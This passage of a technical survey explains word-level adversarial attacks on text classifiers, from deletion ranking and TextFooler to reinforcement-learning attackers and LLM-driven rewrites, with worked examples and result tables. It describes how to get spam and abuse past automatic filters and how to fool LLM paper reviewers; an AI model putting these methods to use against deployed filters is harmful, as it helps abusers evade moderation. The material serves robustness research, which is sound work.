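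Four reviews are too few to judge the policy by. There are no figures for how often it changed the prediction or how many words it needed. There is also no comparison with deleting words in order of their importance scores, although the team already knew how to calculate those scores.

### Deleting one word at a time

That simpler method, which needs no training, later became very common in attacks on text. Yoo, Morris and colleagues (2020), in *Searching for a Search Method*, call it word importance ranking. The attacker deletes each word in turn, records how far the probability of the true label falls, and puts the word back. For the seven-word example this takes eight queries, including one for the original sentence. The attacker then replaces the words in order of importance until the prediction changes.

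A learner could in principle find deletions that the ranking misses, because the effects of deleting several words don't simply add up. In "A superb film with a superb cast", Melbourne's surrogate keeps only the strongest response of each filter, so if one "superb" is deleted, the other may produce almost the same response. Suppose that the probability of "positive" starts at 0.98, falls to 0.97 if either "superb" is deleted, and falls to 0.3 if both are. The ranking would put both words near the bottom. But once a learner had deleted one of them, deleting the other would lower the probability from 0.97 to 0.3.

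Melbourne's settings make it hard to benefit from this. Removing the first "superb" helps only because of a later removal, and a discount factor of 0.01 makes that later benefit almost disappear. If the penalty is 2 per token, the pair isn't worth removing anyway, because the flipped-label loss would fall by 3.555, from 3.912 to 0.357, which is less than the total penalty of 4.

Neither the Melbourne nor the Stanford paper measures how much its learner gained from such interactions. The Melbourne team could easily have tested this by trying every deletion of up to three words. A 20-word sentence has 1,350 such deletions, so if all 521 sentences in the pool had been that long, the test would have taken about 700,000 queries to a small network that the team ran themselves. It would have found the best deletion for every sentence, which a learner can only approximate. A learned policy makes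 more sense for the hotel reviews, since a 120-word review has 288,100 such deletions.

Yoo and colleagues provide some indirect evidence that the gain would have been small. They compared ways of choosing which words to change, keeping the permitted replacements the same, on sentiment classification and on judging whether one sentence follows from another. One method scores all the words once, on the original text, and takes the available replacements into account. Greedy search tests every remaining word again after each change, so it accounts for how earlier changes affect a word's importance. Greedy search was more successful, but only by 2.5% on average.

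Keeping several partial edits at each step can help more. Beam search with a width of eight continues from the eight best edits instead of only the best one. When Yoo and colleagues attacked film reviews with dictionary synonyms, this raised the success rate from 59.4% to 65.8%, but it also raised the average number of queries per successful attack from 69 to 303. Beam search should also avoid some unnecessary edits. *Robustness of Misinformation Classification Systems to Adversarial Examples Through BeamAttack* (2025) uses it partly because replacing words in a fixed order can change more of them than necessary. Its attack can also delete a word instead of replacing it.

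These experiments replaced words and used different classifiers from Melbourne's, so they don't settle how much a learner that deletes words could gain. Yoo and colleagues suggest that for transformers, a newer kind of network, the problem may be approximately "submodular", meaning that each change adds less the more changes have already been made. The sentence with two "superbs" does the opposite, since the second deletion adds far more than the first. If such sentences are rare, a greedy search should come close to the best result.

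*Finding Adversarial Examples for Text Classification* (Lin, 2018), a master's thesis at National Taiwan University, gives better evidence that a learner can save queries. Lin trained a deep Q-network to attack a classifier that judged how a news headline related to an article. At each word of the headline, the learner could either replace the word with a marker for an unknown word or move on. A replacement earned a reward of 1 if it changed the prediction, and otherwise the drop in the probability of the true label minus a penalty of 0.4. Moving on earned 0. Because the reward came immediately, the learner didn't have to trace a final score back to earlier decisions.

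Successes were so rare that the learner seldom trained on one. Lin solved this by storing successes in a separate memory and drawing half of each batch from it. After training on a fifth of 8,000 headline-article pairs, the learner needed an average of 16.38 trials per adversarial example on the rest, compared with 29.44 for blanking out every word in turn.

In making this saving, the learner also skipped many words that would have worked. In a test with 1,000 pairs, it found only 37% of the possible adversarial examples. In another comparison, it found 50% of them in the unused part of the training file but only 22% in a separate test file. Because the program restored the headline before moving to the next word, the experiment did not test how changes to different words interact.

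Saving queries is useful if the target charges for them or limits them. Melbourne's surrogate did neither.

### Why an important word may have no usable substitute

Both the learner and the ranking find words whose removal matters, but an attacker needs words that can be replaced. In the running example, "superb" matters because it is the only clear praise. Synonyms such as "excellent" are also clear praise, so the classifier will probably still predict "positive". An opposite such as "dreadful" would change the true label. The attacker needs a word that readers take as praise and the classifier doesn't, and there may not be one. Words such as "not" often decide the label but are even harder to replace, because they have no real synonyms.

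Deleting "superb" may even change the true label. A reader could easily take "A slow film with a cast" as a complaint, in which case the surrogate's negative label would be correct. The learner would then be rewarded for finding a word that human readers rely on too. This is fine for Li, Monroe and Jurafsky, who wanted to know what a decision was based on. An attacker would rather find accidental associations like "the performance is", which affect the classifier but not the reader. Neither team's reward distinguishes these associations from words that readers also rely on.

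Deleting a word also brings the words on either side together. Part of the drop after removing "superb" might come from the new phrase "with a cast", which wouldn't appear if another adjective replaced "superb". Replacing the word with an unknown-word marker, as Lin did, avoids this problem but still doesn't show whether a good substitute exists.

Experiments by Yoo and colleagues show how much this matters. The table gives the attacks' success rates on 500 film reviews, with the average number of queries per successful attack in brackets. They attacked BERT, a widely used language model that they had trained to classify sentiment. They took replacement words from WordNet, a database of English words and their synonyms, or HowNet, which breaks word meanings into basic units.

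| Order in which the attack replaces words | WordNet | HowNet |
|---|---|---|
| Random | 53.4% (24) | 48.8% (49) |
| By the effect of deleting the word | 54.0% (40) | 53.6% (59) |
| By the effect of blanking it out, multiplied by the effect of its best substitute | 58.2% (71) | 73.6% (205) |

Ranking words by deletion was hardly better than random order with WordNet and somewhat better with HowNet. Considering the best substitute for each word raised the success rate with HowNet by another 20 percentage points. The order probably matters because the attack had to keep the whole text similar to the original, as scored by an automatic measure. If it starts with important words that have only weak substitutes, it uses up the permitted changes before it reaches words with better substitutes.

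Considering the substitutes requires testing them for every word, which explains the 205 queries. Melbourne's learner avoided this testing, but it could use its few removals on words that the substitution step couldn't replace. Zang and colleagues later trained a policy that chooses a word and its replacement in a single action.

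## Choosing the replacement words

After the learner had picked the tokens to change, Li and colleagues looked for replacements in a separate step, which they describe in one paragraph as a set of heuristics. They reasoned that classifiers relying on short runs of words are very sensitive to unknown words. A synonym that is rare in film reviews might therefore cause a classification error while a reader still understands it.

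### Melbourne's synonyms and antonyms

The program looked up synonyms of the chosen token in WordNet with the same part of speech, so that the adjective "slow", for example, wouldn't become the verb "decelerate". It substituted each synonym into the sentence and checked whether the surrogate's loss went down. Replacing a word with a synonym should leave the sentence's true label unchanged.

The team also looked for antonyms that would leave the surrogate's prediction unchanged. Replacing a word with its antonym usually changes the true label, so the unchanged prediction is usually wrong.

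Antonyms fit badly with the way the learner picks words. It selects tokens whose removal pushes the surrogate towards the flipped label, and replacing a token with a word the surrogate wasn't trained on has much the same effect as removing it. If the replacement is an antonym, though, the flipped label becomes correct, so the surrogate classifies the sentence correctly. An antonym of a word of praise fools the surrogate only if the surrogate still treats it as praise, and such an antonym is much harder to find than an unfamiliar word. The paper doesn't report how many of the 42 submitted pairs used antonyms.

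The team noticed two other patterns in the sentences that had fooled the contest's classifiers. Some mixed sentiments, as in "love to waste your time", where "love" is positive but the phrase is a complaint. Others used idioms containing a misleading word. According to Li and colleagues, "rock" appears mostly in positive contexts, so a classifier may take "on the rocks" as praise, although it means "in trouble".

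Both phrases are negative, but whether they change the true label depends on the original sentence, which the paper doesn't give for either. Changing "want to waste your time" to "love to waste your time" would keep the label negative, but changing "love to spend your time" to "love to waste your time" would reverse it. The program also sometimes mixed sentiments in a way that left the label unclear, as in "I don't like this lovely movie", which could be a contradiction or a joke.

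Ettinger and colleagues print two of the Melbourne pairs. In one, "unexpected delight" became "thrill", and the label stayed positive. This fooled Cho's baseline but not the surrogate, which classified both sentences as positive. In the other pair, the words are in a different order and the label changes from positive to negative. Li and colleagues don't describe a step that reorders words.

### Six candidates for "superb"

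Suppose the program tries six replacements in "A slow film with a superb cast". The original sentence has a 0.9 probability of "positive" and a flipped-label loss of 2.303. All the probabilities are invented.

| Replacement | Probability of "positive" | Flipped-label loss | True label | Is the surrogate wrong? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| excellent | 0.92 | 2.526 | positive | no |
| brilliant | 0.88 | 2.120 | positive | no |
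| formidable | 0.30 | 0.357 | positive | yes |
| palmary | 0.12 | 0.128 | positive | yes |
| laughable | 0.70 | 1.204 | negative | yes |
| dreadful | 0.02 | 0.020 | negative | no |

"Excellent" raises the loss, and "brilliant" barely lowers it. "Dreadful" has the lowest loss but reverses the true label. "Laughable" works as an antonym if the surrogate has learned to associate laughing with praise for comedies.

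A program that simply picks the synonym with the lowest loss will choose "palmary" from the four words of praise. It is an obscure word for "outstanding", and the surrogate treats it almost like a gap because the word was not in its training data. Most readers have never seen the word either, so they may have to guess whether the cast is good. "Formidable" fools the surrogate less thoroughly but is a much better adversarial example.

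### Why most later attacks allow only synonyms

The shared task was meant to find the limits of classifiers. A classifier reaches such a limit when it misses a change in meaning or reacts to a harmless change. Allowing both kinds of change was practical because breakers labeled every sentence themselves.

Most later attacks have no such step. The program assigns the original text's label to the altered text and counts a success when the classifier predicts a different label. This is correct only if the edit has kept the true label, and it is hard to check automatically whether an antonym has reversed that label. *Word-level Textual Adversarial Attacking as Combinatorial Optimization* gives the example of a classifier that predicts a person's gender. Changing "she" to "he" changes the classifier's answer, but the new answer is right.

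Real attackers usually want to keep the text's true label too. *From Insight to Exploit* (Sultana, Rashid and colleagues, 2025) describes someone who wants to get spam or abuse past an automatic filter, and whose message has to remain spam or abuse to serve its purpose.

### TextFooler

*Is BERT Really Robust?* (Jin, Jin and colleagues, 2019) introduced TextFooler, an attack that became a standard baseline. It needs the target model's output probabilities but no access to its internals.

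TextFooler first ranks the words by importance, scoring each one by how much deleting it lowers the probability of the originally predicted label. If the deletion changes the prediction, the score also includes the rise in the new label's probability. For example, if deleting "superb" lowers "positive" from 0.9 to 0.1, "negative" rises by the same amount, and the word scores 0.8 + 0.8 = 1.6. TextFooler leaves out very common words such as "the".

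For the highest-ranked word, it collects up to 50 candidates from a set of word vectors, or embeddings. Ordinary ones are a poor source of synonyms because "good" and "bad" appear in similar sentences and so get similar vectors. TextFooler uses "counter-fitted" vectors, whose makers moved known synonyms closer together and antonyms further apart. It measures closeness by cosine similarity, which is 1 when two vectors point in the same direction, and requires a value above 0.7. (The version that Hauser, Meng and colleagues (2021), in *BERT is Robust! A Case Against Synonym-Based Adversarial Examples in Text Classification*, tested required only 0.5.)

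Two filters then narrow the candidates. The first removes those with a different part of speech. The second puts each remaining candidate into the text and removes it if the result is not similar enough to the original, as measured by the Universal Sentence Encoder, a network that turns a sentence into a single vector. The paper's text describes the comparison this way, but its pseudocode compares each new version with the previous one, which would let the meaning drift a little with every swap.

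TextFooler then queries the target with the remaining candidates. If any of them change the prediction, it picks the one whose sentence is most similar to the original and stops. Otherwise it keeps the candidate that lowers the true label's probability the most, if any does, and moves on to the next word. It fails if it runs out of words. In the running example, "palmary" and "formidable" would both change the prediction, so TextFooler would choose between them using the sentence encoder's similarity scores and ignore the lower loss of "palmary".

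Jin and colleagues attacked a convolutional network much like Melbourne's on sentences from the collection that supplied the contest's training data. Its accuracy fell from 78.0% to 2.8%. TextFooler changed 14.3% of the words, about three in an average sentence of 20, and needed 123 queries per sentence. BERT's accuracy fell from 86.0% to 11.5%. With one or two swaps, HotFlip had found adversarial examples for only 2% of such sentences. Some of the difference comes from TextFooler making more swaps, but some probably comes from accepting worse replacements.

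TextFooler changed a reviewer's complaint about characters in "impossibly contrived situations" to "impossibly engineered circumstances", which loses some of the criticism. In another sentence, it changed "melrose place" to "melrose spot", although the reviewer meant the television series *Melrose Place*. A word's vector is the same wherever the word appears, so it can't show that "place" is part of a title.

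Without the sentence filter, the replacement words fit worse. "Melrose place" became "melrose mise", and faces that were "very expressive" became "very diction". "Diction" is a noun, so the part-of-speech filter should have caught it. Removing the sentence filter also lowered BERT's accuracy on the film reviews further, from 11.5% to 6.2%.

### How many of the candidates are synonyms?

Chiang and Lee (2022), in *Are Synonym Substitution Attacks Really Synonym Substitution Attacks?*, checked where replacement words come from. They began with an attack that uses WordNet, as Melbourne's did. WordNet groups synonyms by sense, but the attack pooled the synonyms from all of a word's senses. For "recommend" in "I highly recommend it", the pool contains "commend", which is a reasonable substitute, but also "urge", which belongs to another sense. "Urge" is a verb too, so a part-of-speech filter doesn't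 remove it.

The attack had replaced 26,600 words in news stories. Only 20% of the replacements matched the sense of the original word, while 75% were synonyms of some other sense. These figures are approximate, because a program guessed the sense of each original word. Melbourne's step may well have also chosen synonyms of the wrong sense, since Li and colleagues don't mention word senses.

Chiang and Lee also sorted lists of 30 candidates produced in three other ways. The first used counter-fitted vectors. The other two used BERT as a masked language model, a network trained to fill in missing words from the text on both sides, with the word either hidden or left visible. On average, the lists contained:

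| Type of candidate | Counter-fitted vectors | BERT, word hidden | BERT, word visible |
|---|---|---|---|
| Synonym in the right sense | 0.22 | 0.08 | 0.14 |
| Synonym in another sense | 1.01 | 0.36 | 0.58 |
| Antonym | 0 | 0.06 | 0.09 |
| Another form of the same word | 1.55 | 0.57 | 1.19 |
| Anything else | 27.22 | 28.93 | 27.99 |

The last row looks worse than it is because Chiang and Lee counted a word as a synonym only if WordNet listed it, and WordNet lists very few. In the experiments in *Word-level Textual Adversarial Attacking as Combinatorial Optimization*, WordNet supplied only about three substitutes per word, so even a very good list of 30 would fall mostly under "anything else". Chiang and Lee describe most of the words in that row as unrelated, but they didn't ask people to judge them.

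They also found that the filters miss many bad candidates. Counter-fitted vectors are very good at excluding antonyms, but they hardly distinguish the right sense of a word from a wrong one. Raising the similarity threshold favours other forms of the same word, such as "recommends" for "recommend", which usually make the sentence ungrammatical. The sentence encoder gave antonyms about the same scores as synonyms. Similarity stayed at roughly 0.80 or higher even when random common words replaced up to ten words in a news story, and many attacks set their threshold at about 0.85 or lower. The encoder gives two texts a high similarity score if they share most of their words, whatever the other words mean.

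### Sememes: more substitutes, looser meanings

*Word-level Textual Adversarial Attacking as Combinatorial Optimization* uses sememes, HowNet's basic units of meaning, because WordNet has so few synonyms. About 2,000 sememes describe more than 100,000 English and Chinese words. One word can replace another if they have the same part of speech and at least one sense of the first has exactly the same sememes as a sense of the second.

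On short film reviews, sememes gave 11 substitutes per word, while WordNet and filtered word vectors each gave about three. With the same search method, attacks on BERT succeeded 91.2% of the time using sememes, 80.9% using WordNet and 74.4% using word vectors.

The paper illustrates the difference with "pie" in "She breaks the pie dish". WordNet had no substitute. The vectors produced "tart" and "cake" but also "shoemaker", presumably because a cobbler can be a pie or a person who mends shoes. The sememes produced 63 words, including "cake", "pizza", "ham" and "popcorn".

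Matching words by their sememes tends to give words of the same kind, such as "ham" and "pie", rather than words with the same meaning. This may not matter in a film review, because the opinion of the film stays the same. It matters much more when a classifier judges whether one sentence follows from another.

When the target was BERT, human readers gave the original label to 72% of the reviews altered by the sememe attack, 66.5% of those altered by the attack using WordNet, and 74.5% of those altered by the attack using word vectors. The differences weren't statistically significant, and the three attacks also used different search methods, so these results don't show that one source of replacement words is better.

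### Masked language models: fluent but unfaithful

A masked language model takes into account the rest of the sentence, which word vectors and dictionaries ignore. In *BERT-ATTACK*, Li, Ma and colleagues (2020) used BERT to find replacements for attacks on other copies of BERT. They left the original word visible, because a model that sees only "I like the ___" has no reason to prefer "cat" to "dog". Chiang and Lee list BERT-ATTACK among the methods that hide the word, but the BERT-ATTACK paper describes leaving it visible. Running the model once gives candidates for every position.

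On long film reviews, BERT-Attack reduced accuracy from 90.9% to 11.4%, slightly lower than TextFooler's 13.6%. It also changed fewer words (4.4% rather than 6.1%) and needed fewer than half as many queries.

Some of the method's edits fool the classifier while barely changing the meaning. In a complaint about a television adaptation, changing "story" to "plot" made the classifier call the review positive. Other edits are less natural. In another review, "I highly recommend it" became "I inordinately recommend it", which is grammatical but odd, since "inordinately" means "too much".

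The typical error is a word that fits the sentence but means something else. In "A slow film with a superb cast", "large" and "terrible" would fit in place of "superb" as well as "excellent" would. Li, Ma and colleagues used a dictionary to remove known antonyms when attacking sentiment classifiers, but acknowledged that some antonyms and irrelevant words still got through. When Hauser and colleagues asked people to rate single swaps in context, swaps from counter-fitted vectors scored highest, followed by those from WordNet and then those from masked models.

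To test how much the attacks depended on loose candidates, Hauser and colleagues also required every replacement to have a counter-fitted similarity of at least 0.5 to the original word. On news stories, BERT-Attack's success rate fell from 79% to 21% and the WordNet attack's from 65% to 16%. The requirement also excludes some good substitutes, so not all of the lost successes were bad examples. But it is modest, and most of the successes didn't meet it.

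### Large language models

The older sources are still in use. *Vulnerability of Natural Language Classifiers to Evolutionary Generated Adversarial Text* (2026) describes attacks that use counter-fitted vectors and masked models in its overview of word-level methods. *Breaking the Reviewer* (2025) uses TextFooler and BERT-Attack against large language models that review scientific papers. These attacks changed about 7% to 14% of the text, and the automatic similarity scores were above 0.98. Such scores are weak evidence that the meaning survived, because most of the text was unchanged.

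An attacker can also ask a large language model for the replacements. One method that *Confidence Elicitation* (2025) uses for comparison tells the model to swap words for synonyms without changing the meaning, then checks whether the new text fools the model. It tries up to twenty times.

Sultana and colleagues built a more elaborate attack that isn't limited to single words. One model explains why the target gave its label, a second turns the explanation into instructions, a third rewrites the text, and a fourth scores how similar the result is to the original. If the text fails to fool the target or isn't similar enough, the process repeats, for up to eight rounds. The attack needs only the target's label, not its probabilities. A version that needs less compute uses one model for both the analysis and the rewriting.

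When GPT-4o, a 2024 model, was both attacker and target, the full version of the attack succeeded on 51.5% of spam text messages and 96.8% of hate speech. An earlier attack that used typos, synonyms and unguided paraphrases succeeded on at most about 1% of the texts in any of the five datasets, even without its usual quality filters.

The similarity check was again a weak point. With Llama-3-70B in every role, the cheaper version fooled the target on 74.0% of spam text messages, compared with 63.5% for the full version. But Sultana and colleagues read the results and found that many of the cheaper version's texts were just short fragments of the originals, which Llama had still scored as very similar. A fragment of a spam message may no longer advertise anything, which would make "not spam" the right answer. With GPT-4o, which they recommend for the similarity check, the cheaper version succeeded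 25.3% of the time, about half as often as the full one.

*RL-ATTACK* (2026) trains a model to propose the replacement words. Its reward combines the effect on the target's confidence in the true label with a similarity score from the Universal Sentence Encoder, balanced by an adjustable weight. If the encoder scores an antonym as highly as a synonym, as it did in Chiang and Lee's tests, this reward does little to discourage antonyms.

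## Learning the word and its replacement together

Melbourne's learner could pick a word even if no replacement for it would work. A learner that also makes the substitution doesn't have this problem, because its reward depends on the new word as well as the position. Zang, Hou and colleagues (2020) built one in *Learning to Attack* to reduce the number of queries an attack needs. They thought existing attacks needed so many queries because those attacks followed fixed search rules and learned nothing from failed attempts.

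### A probability for every word and every substitute

When the target returns probabilities, the policy for a sentence is two sets of numbers. The first gives each word's probability of being the next one changed, and the second gives the probability of each candidate substitute for each word. Both start out uniform, so each word in a sentence of m words has a 1/m probability of being chosen. Candidates can come from any of the usual sources, such as WordNet or word vectors.

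In each round, the program draws up to 25% of the words at random, following the first set of probabilities and never drawing the same word twice. It draws a substitute for each, makes the swaps one at a time, and queries the target after every swap. If the prediction becomes wrong, the attack is over. Otherwise the program calculates a reward for each swap:

rₜ = P(true label | original) − P(true label | text after swap t)

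With two classes, the drop in the original label's probability equals the rise in the flipped label's. Each swap's return is its own reward plus the rewards of later swaps, discounted by a factor of 0.4. A policy-gradient step then makes the sampled words and substitutes more likely in proportion to their returns, and the next round starts again from the original sentence.

### One update on eight words

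The example sentence "A slow film with a truly superb cast" is shorter than the experiments' ten-word minimum, to keep the arithmetic simple. Each word starts with a probability of 0.125, and the 25% limit allows two swaps per round. Suppose "film" has two candidates, "superb" has four, including "splendid" and "formidable", and the target gives "positive" a probability of 0.9.

The program first changes "film" to "picture", which lowers the probability to 0.85. It then changes "superb" to "splendid", which lowers it to 0.60. The prediction is still "positive", so the round has failed. The rewards are 0.05 and 0.30, and the returns are

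film: 0.05 + 0.4 × 0.30 = 0.17

superb: 0.30

The policy gradient multiplies each return by the slope of the logarithm of the chosen action's probability. If the probability p is itself the adjustable parameter, as Zang and colleagues describe it, that slope is 1/p. Ignoring a small correction for not drawing a word twice, and using their learning rate of 0.2 for positions, the new values are

film: 0.125 + 0.2 × 0.17 / 0.125 = 0.397

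superb: 0.125 + 0.2 × 0.30 / 0.125 = 0.605

Dividing the eight values by their new total, 1.752, gives 0.227 for "film", 0.345 for "superb" and 0.071 for each of the others. The learning rate for substitutes is 0.5, so "splendid" rises from 0.25 to 0.25 + 0.5 × 0.30 / 0.25 = 0.85, which becomes 0.531 after dividing by the total for the four candidates to replace "superb". The other three candidates fall to 0.156 each.

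In the next round, the chance that "superb" is one of the two words rises from 25% to about 61%, and the chance of trying "splendid" rises from 6% to 32%. Because "superb" comes up more often, the chance of trying "formidable", which the learner hasn't tested yet, also rises, but only from 6% to 9%. If "formidable" would fool the target, the learner may waste several rounds on "splendid" first. Any swap that lowers the true label's probability becomes more likely, even if a better one is available.

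Dividing by the total is an assumption, because the paper's main text doesn't explain how the probabilities keep adding up to 1. Many programs instead store a score for each word and convert the scores to probabilities. With the same learning rate, that method would raise "superb" only from 0.125 to 0.131, and the learner would still be choosing almost at random after dozens of rounds.

The reward can also credit a swap for the effect of earlier ones, because it compares each text with the original rather than with the text just before the swap. If the program had made the same two swaps in the opposite order, "picture" would have received the full reward of 0.30, even though nearly all of it was due to "splendid". Over many rounds with different pairs and orders, these errors should partly even out.

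### How many queries it saved

Zang and colleagues compared their learner with three other searches, using the same candidates for both in each comparison. The genetic algorithm keeps a population of altered sentences and combines the most successful ones. The greedy method ranks words partly by the effect of their best substitute. Particle swarm optimisation, the search used in the sememe attack described earlier, also keeps a population. They attacked three large pre-trained models (ALBERT, XLNet and RoBERTa) and a commercial sentiment service from Microsoft. SST-2 is a collection of film-review sentences labelled positive or negative. The table gives the average number of queries per attacked text.

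| Search and candidates | ALBERT, SST-2 | XLNet, news | RoBERTa, sentence pairs | Microsoft, SST-2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Genetic algorithm, word vectors | 365.69 | 639.68 | 228.44 | 27.65 |
| Learner, word vectors | 83.96 | 77.69 | 48.14 | 17.83 |
| Greedy, WordNet synonyms | 101.15 | 173.03 | 85.61 | 100.06 |
| Learner, WordNet synonyms | 92.51 | 153.17 | 47.49 | 58.42 |
| Particle swarm, sememes | 177.85 | 212.24 | 71.81 | 65.22 |
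| Learner, sememes | 80.85 | 92.81 | 38.64 | 53.54 |

The learner needed fewer queries in every comparison and had the highest success rates, which the paper shows as graphs. Human readers found its examples about as valid as those from the other methods.

Against ALBERT, the learner needed less than a quarter as many queries as the genetic algorithm, but only 9% fewer than the greedy method. Learning can save few queries when the replacements are synonyms, because a 19-word sentence with about three WordNet synonyms per word has only 57 possible single swaps, and an attacker can try them all.

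The learner learns a separate set of probabilities for each sentence, and the program discards them before the next. Zang and colleagues tried starting from a policy trained on other sentences, but found that the small improvement didn't justify the extra time. The savings in the table therefore come from a better search within each sentence, not from experience with earlier ones.

For targets that return only labels, the attack starts from a policy that Zang and colleagues had already trained on a surrogate, BERT, whose probabilities they could see. They did this because, with no probabilities to compare, every failed swap gets the same reward of −1, which gives the learner little information. In the policy, a small network on top of a frozen copy of BERT predicts which words to change, and each word in the vocabulary has its own set of substitute probabilities that doesn't depend on the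 sentence.

Against ALBERT, the label-only learner needed 69.79 queries on average with word vectors, compared with 299.14 for the genetic algorithm. This is also fewer than the 83.96 it needed with probabilities, though the average leaves out the queries to the surrogate during training.

The exception was MeaningCloud, another commercial sentiment service, where the learner needed more queries than the genetic algorithm with word vectors (33.90 against 29.48) but fewer with sememes (33.24 against 49.45). MeaningCloud classified only 72.75% of the ordinary sentences correctly, so it may have been so easy to fool that training a policy helped little. Each query to the commercial services took about a second, and 100 queries cost about $0.20, so Zang and colleagues stopped those attacks at 300 queries instead of the usual 1,000.

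The researchers also retrained ALBERT with adversarial examples added to its training data. Examples from the learner reduced the success of later attacks more than examples from the particle swarm did, even when the later attack also used a particle swarm. The paper shows this only in a graph and doesn't report whether the retrained model got worse at classifying ordinary sentences.

### RL-ATTACK: learned replacements, ranked positions

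*RL-ATTACK* learns from many texts, but it learns only the replacements. Its attacker is a copy of BERT in which only the final part, which proposes words, is trained, so about 0.6 million of its 109.5 million parameters can change. At any position, the attacker can propose any of the 30,522 tokens in BERT's vocabulary, including word fragments and single letters.

In training, the program picks positions at random, so that the attacker learns replacements that work anywhere in a text. It samples a new token for each position, queries the target once with the result, and calculates a reward r for the whole altered text. It then adjusts the attacker to increase

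r · Σ log A(new token at position j | original text)

where A is the probability that the attacker gave to the token it sampled, and the sum runs over the changed positions. All the changed tokens get the same reward, so if one of three did all the work, the other two become more likely too. Different combinations across thousands of texts should correct this.

During an attack, the program ranks the positions by word importance, as TextFooler does, and keeps the top three. The attacker then proposes 40 tokens for each position. The program tests them one by one, keeps the most damaging ones, and stops when the prediction changes or the queries run out. A word can therefore still rank high without having a good substitute, but this is much less of a problem than it was for Melbourne, because there are 30,522 tokens to choose from and the new one doesn't have to be a synonym.

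*RL-ATTACK* tries three versions of the adversarial part of the reward. With C for the target's probability of the true label, they are

A: C(before) − C(after)

B: sigmoid(C(before) − C(after))

C: C(before) × (C(before) − C(after))

The sigmoid function maps any number to a value between 0 and 1. The next table uses invented probabilities to apply the three rewards to a two-class sentiment classifier. It also shows the fall in the flipped-label loss, which is how Melbourne's objective would measure the same edits.

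| Probability of "positive" | Reward A | Reward B | Reward C | Fall in flipped-label loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 → 0.3 | 0.60 | 0.646 | 0.54 | 1.946 |
| 0.99 → 0.6 | 0.39 | 0.596 | 0.386 | 3.689 |
| 0.6 → 0.45 | 0.15 | 0.537 | 0.09 | 0.318 |
| 0.9 → 0.95 | −0.05 | 0.488 | −0.045 | −0.693 |

With two classes, reward A is exactly the rise in the flipped label's probability. Reward B ranks edits in the same order but gives them much closer values. The paper describes it as penalising edits that raise the target's confidence, but such an edit still earns almost 0.5, and one that leaves the confidence unchanged earns exactly 0.5. This constant 0.5 averages out in a policy gradient but makes individual updates noisier. Reward C gives more weight to texts the target was confident about. None of the three includes a bonus for changing the prediction, so the second edit in the table, which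 fails, earns more than the third, which succeeds.

In the experiments with classifiers, BERT had to judge whether the second of two sentences follows from the first, contradicts it or does neither. All three rewards use only the true label, so they push the target away from that label without favoring either wrong answer, and any wrong answer counts as a success.

The program trained on the training sets of SNLI and MNLI, two large collections of such pairs. When attacking the test pairs, it could change only the second sentence. The results include an "untrained" attacker, the same program with an ordinary BERT proposing the tokens. Each cell gives the target's accuracy after the attack, followed by the average number of queries.

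| Attack | SNLI | MNLI, matched | MNLI, mismatched |
|---|---|---|---|
| *RL-ATTACK* | 2.03% (13) | 0.90% (15) | 0.80% (16) |
| Untrained BERT | 5.73% (18) | 3.00% (14) | 2.10% (32) |
| TextFooler | 4.00% (60) | 9.60% (78) | 8.3% (86) |
| BERT-Attack | 5.73% (16) | 7.90% (19) | 7.00% (24) |

"Matched" pairs come from the same kinds of text as the training data, and "mismatched" pairs come from other kinds. Four attacks that see only the target's labels reached 1.30% on SNLI, but they used 1,000 queries.

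The untrained attacker reduced accuracy to between 2% and 6%, and training removed more than half of what was left. Training therefore helped, but most of the success came without reinforcement learning. The freedom to insert any token probably matters more. In the paper's example, the attack replaces the full stop after "among those people" with the letter "g", which produces "peopleg". A reader would take this for a typing error, and the right answer stays the same, but BERT changes its answer from "follows", with 92% confidence, to "neutral", with 58%.

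Other replacements, such as "woman" for "man", could change the right answer, and nothing in the procedure prevents them. The reward has an optional similarity term, but its weight was zero in these experiments. *RL-ATTACK* acknowledges that it has no constraint on grammar. It also reports no check by human readers, so nobody knows how many of the successes are adversarial examples. The evidence that meaning is preserved is the Universal Sentence Encoder's similarity score, which was 0.65 on SNLI, compared with 0.45 for TextFooler. But this score is a poor measure of whether the right answer has stayed the same.

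The reported share of changed tokens is also too low. On SNLI it is 5.1%, but changing one word of an eight-word sentence already changes 12.5% of it. The figure makes sense if the denominator includes the first sentence, which the attack couldn't change. If the figures for TextFooler (18.5%) and BERT-Attack (12.4%) count only the second sentence, the comparison is unfair to those two attacks.

### Learning which word to change next

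Fang, Cheng and colleagues (2023) made the opposite choice in *Modeling Adversarial Attack on Pre-trained Language Models as Sequential Decision Making* and trained the part that picks positions. Their method, SDM-Attack, feeds the current text to a BERT encoder, with marks on words that are off limits because they are very common or have already been changed. The policy picks one word. The program then tests up to 50 synonyms from counter-fitted vectors, keeps the one with the highest reward, and returns the altered text to the policy for its next choice.

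The reward for a swap is the drop in the true label's probability since the previous step, so "picture" would earn 0.05 in the example above regardless of the order. The last step earns 1 if the attack succeeds and −1 if it fails. The program subtracts a penalty if the text becomes less predictable to the language model GPT-2, and a smaller penalty if the text becomes less similar to the original.

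On film-review sentences, the attack fooled BERT 85.6% of the time, compared with 83.2% for BERT-Attack and 80.5% for TextFooler. Across the six datasets Fang and colleagues tested, it beat the next best attack by 0.6 to 5.3 percentage points. This fits the earlier evidence that reconsidering the order after each change helps only a little. The bigger advantage is speed on long reviews, because the policy doesn't have to run the target model once per word to rank the words.

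Crowd workers gave the correct label to 90% of a sample of altered film reviews and 95% of the originals. They also gave top marks for fluency to a sentence containing "captivated of her own creation", where "of" should be "by".

### One edit for every text that contains the word

In *ReinforceBug* (Sabir, Babar and Gaire, 2021), the learner works on a whole collection of texts at once. The program first lists the collection's important words by deleting each frequent word from all the texts that contain it and averaging the effect on the target. The learner then chooses a word, one of 14 kinds of edit, and a specific result of that edit. The program applies the edit to every text that contains the word and hasn't yet fooled the target. A single policy therefore chooses both the word and its replacement, and it has to find edits that work in many contexts.

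Some edits are substitutions, while others insert or drop a letter, swap in a character that looks the same, write "8" for "eight", or add a related word. The target changed its label for one tweet about a day off to spam when the program changed "with my family" to "with my family relatives". The program never changes web addresses in spam, because a message that links to the wrong site no longer works as spam. It also rejects edits that cause too many spelling or grammar errors or reduce the similarity score to 0.60 or less.

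On restaurant and business reviews that the learner hadn't seen, the attack succeeded 46.19% of the time and took about 39 hours, compared with 39.33% and about 64 hours for TextFooler. It was also faster on two kinds of spam and on abusive comments, though none of these times include training. TextFooler can only use synonyms, so part of the difference in success must come from the attack's wider choice of edits. On spam tweets, where both attacks succeeded less than 13% of the time, learning and the extra edits together made almost no difference to the success rate.

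### Training the classifier alongside the attacker

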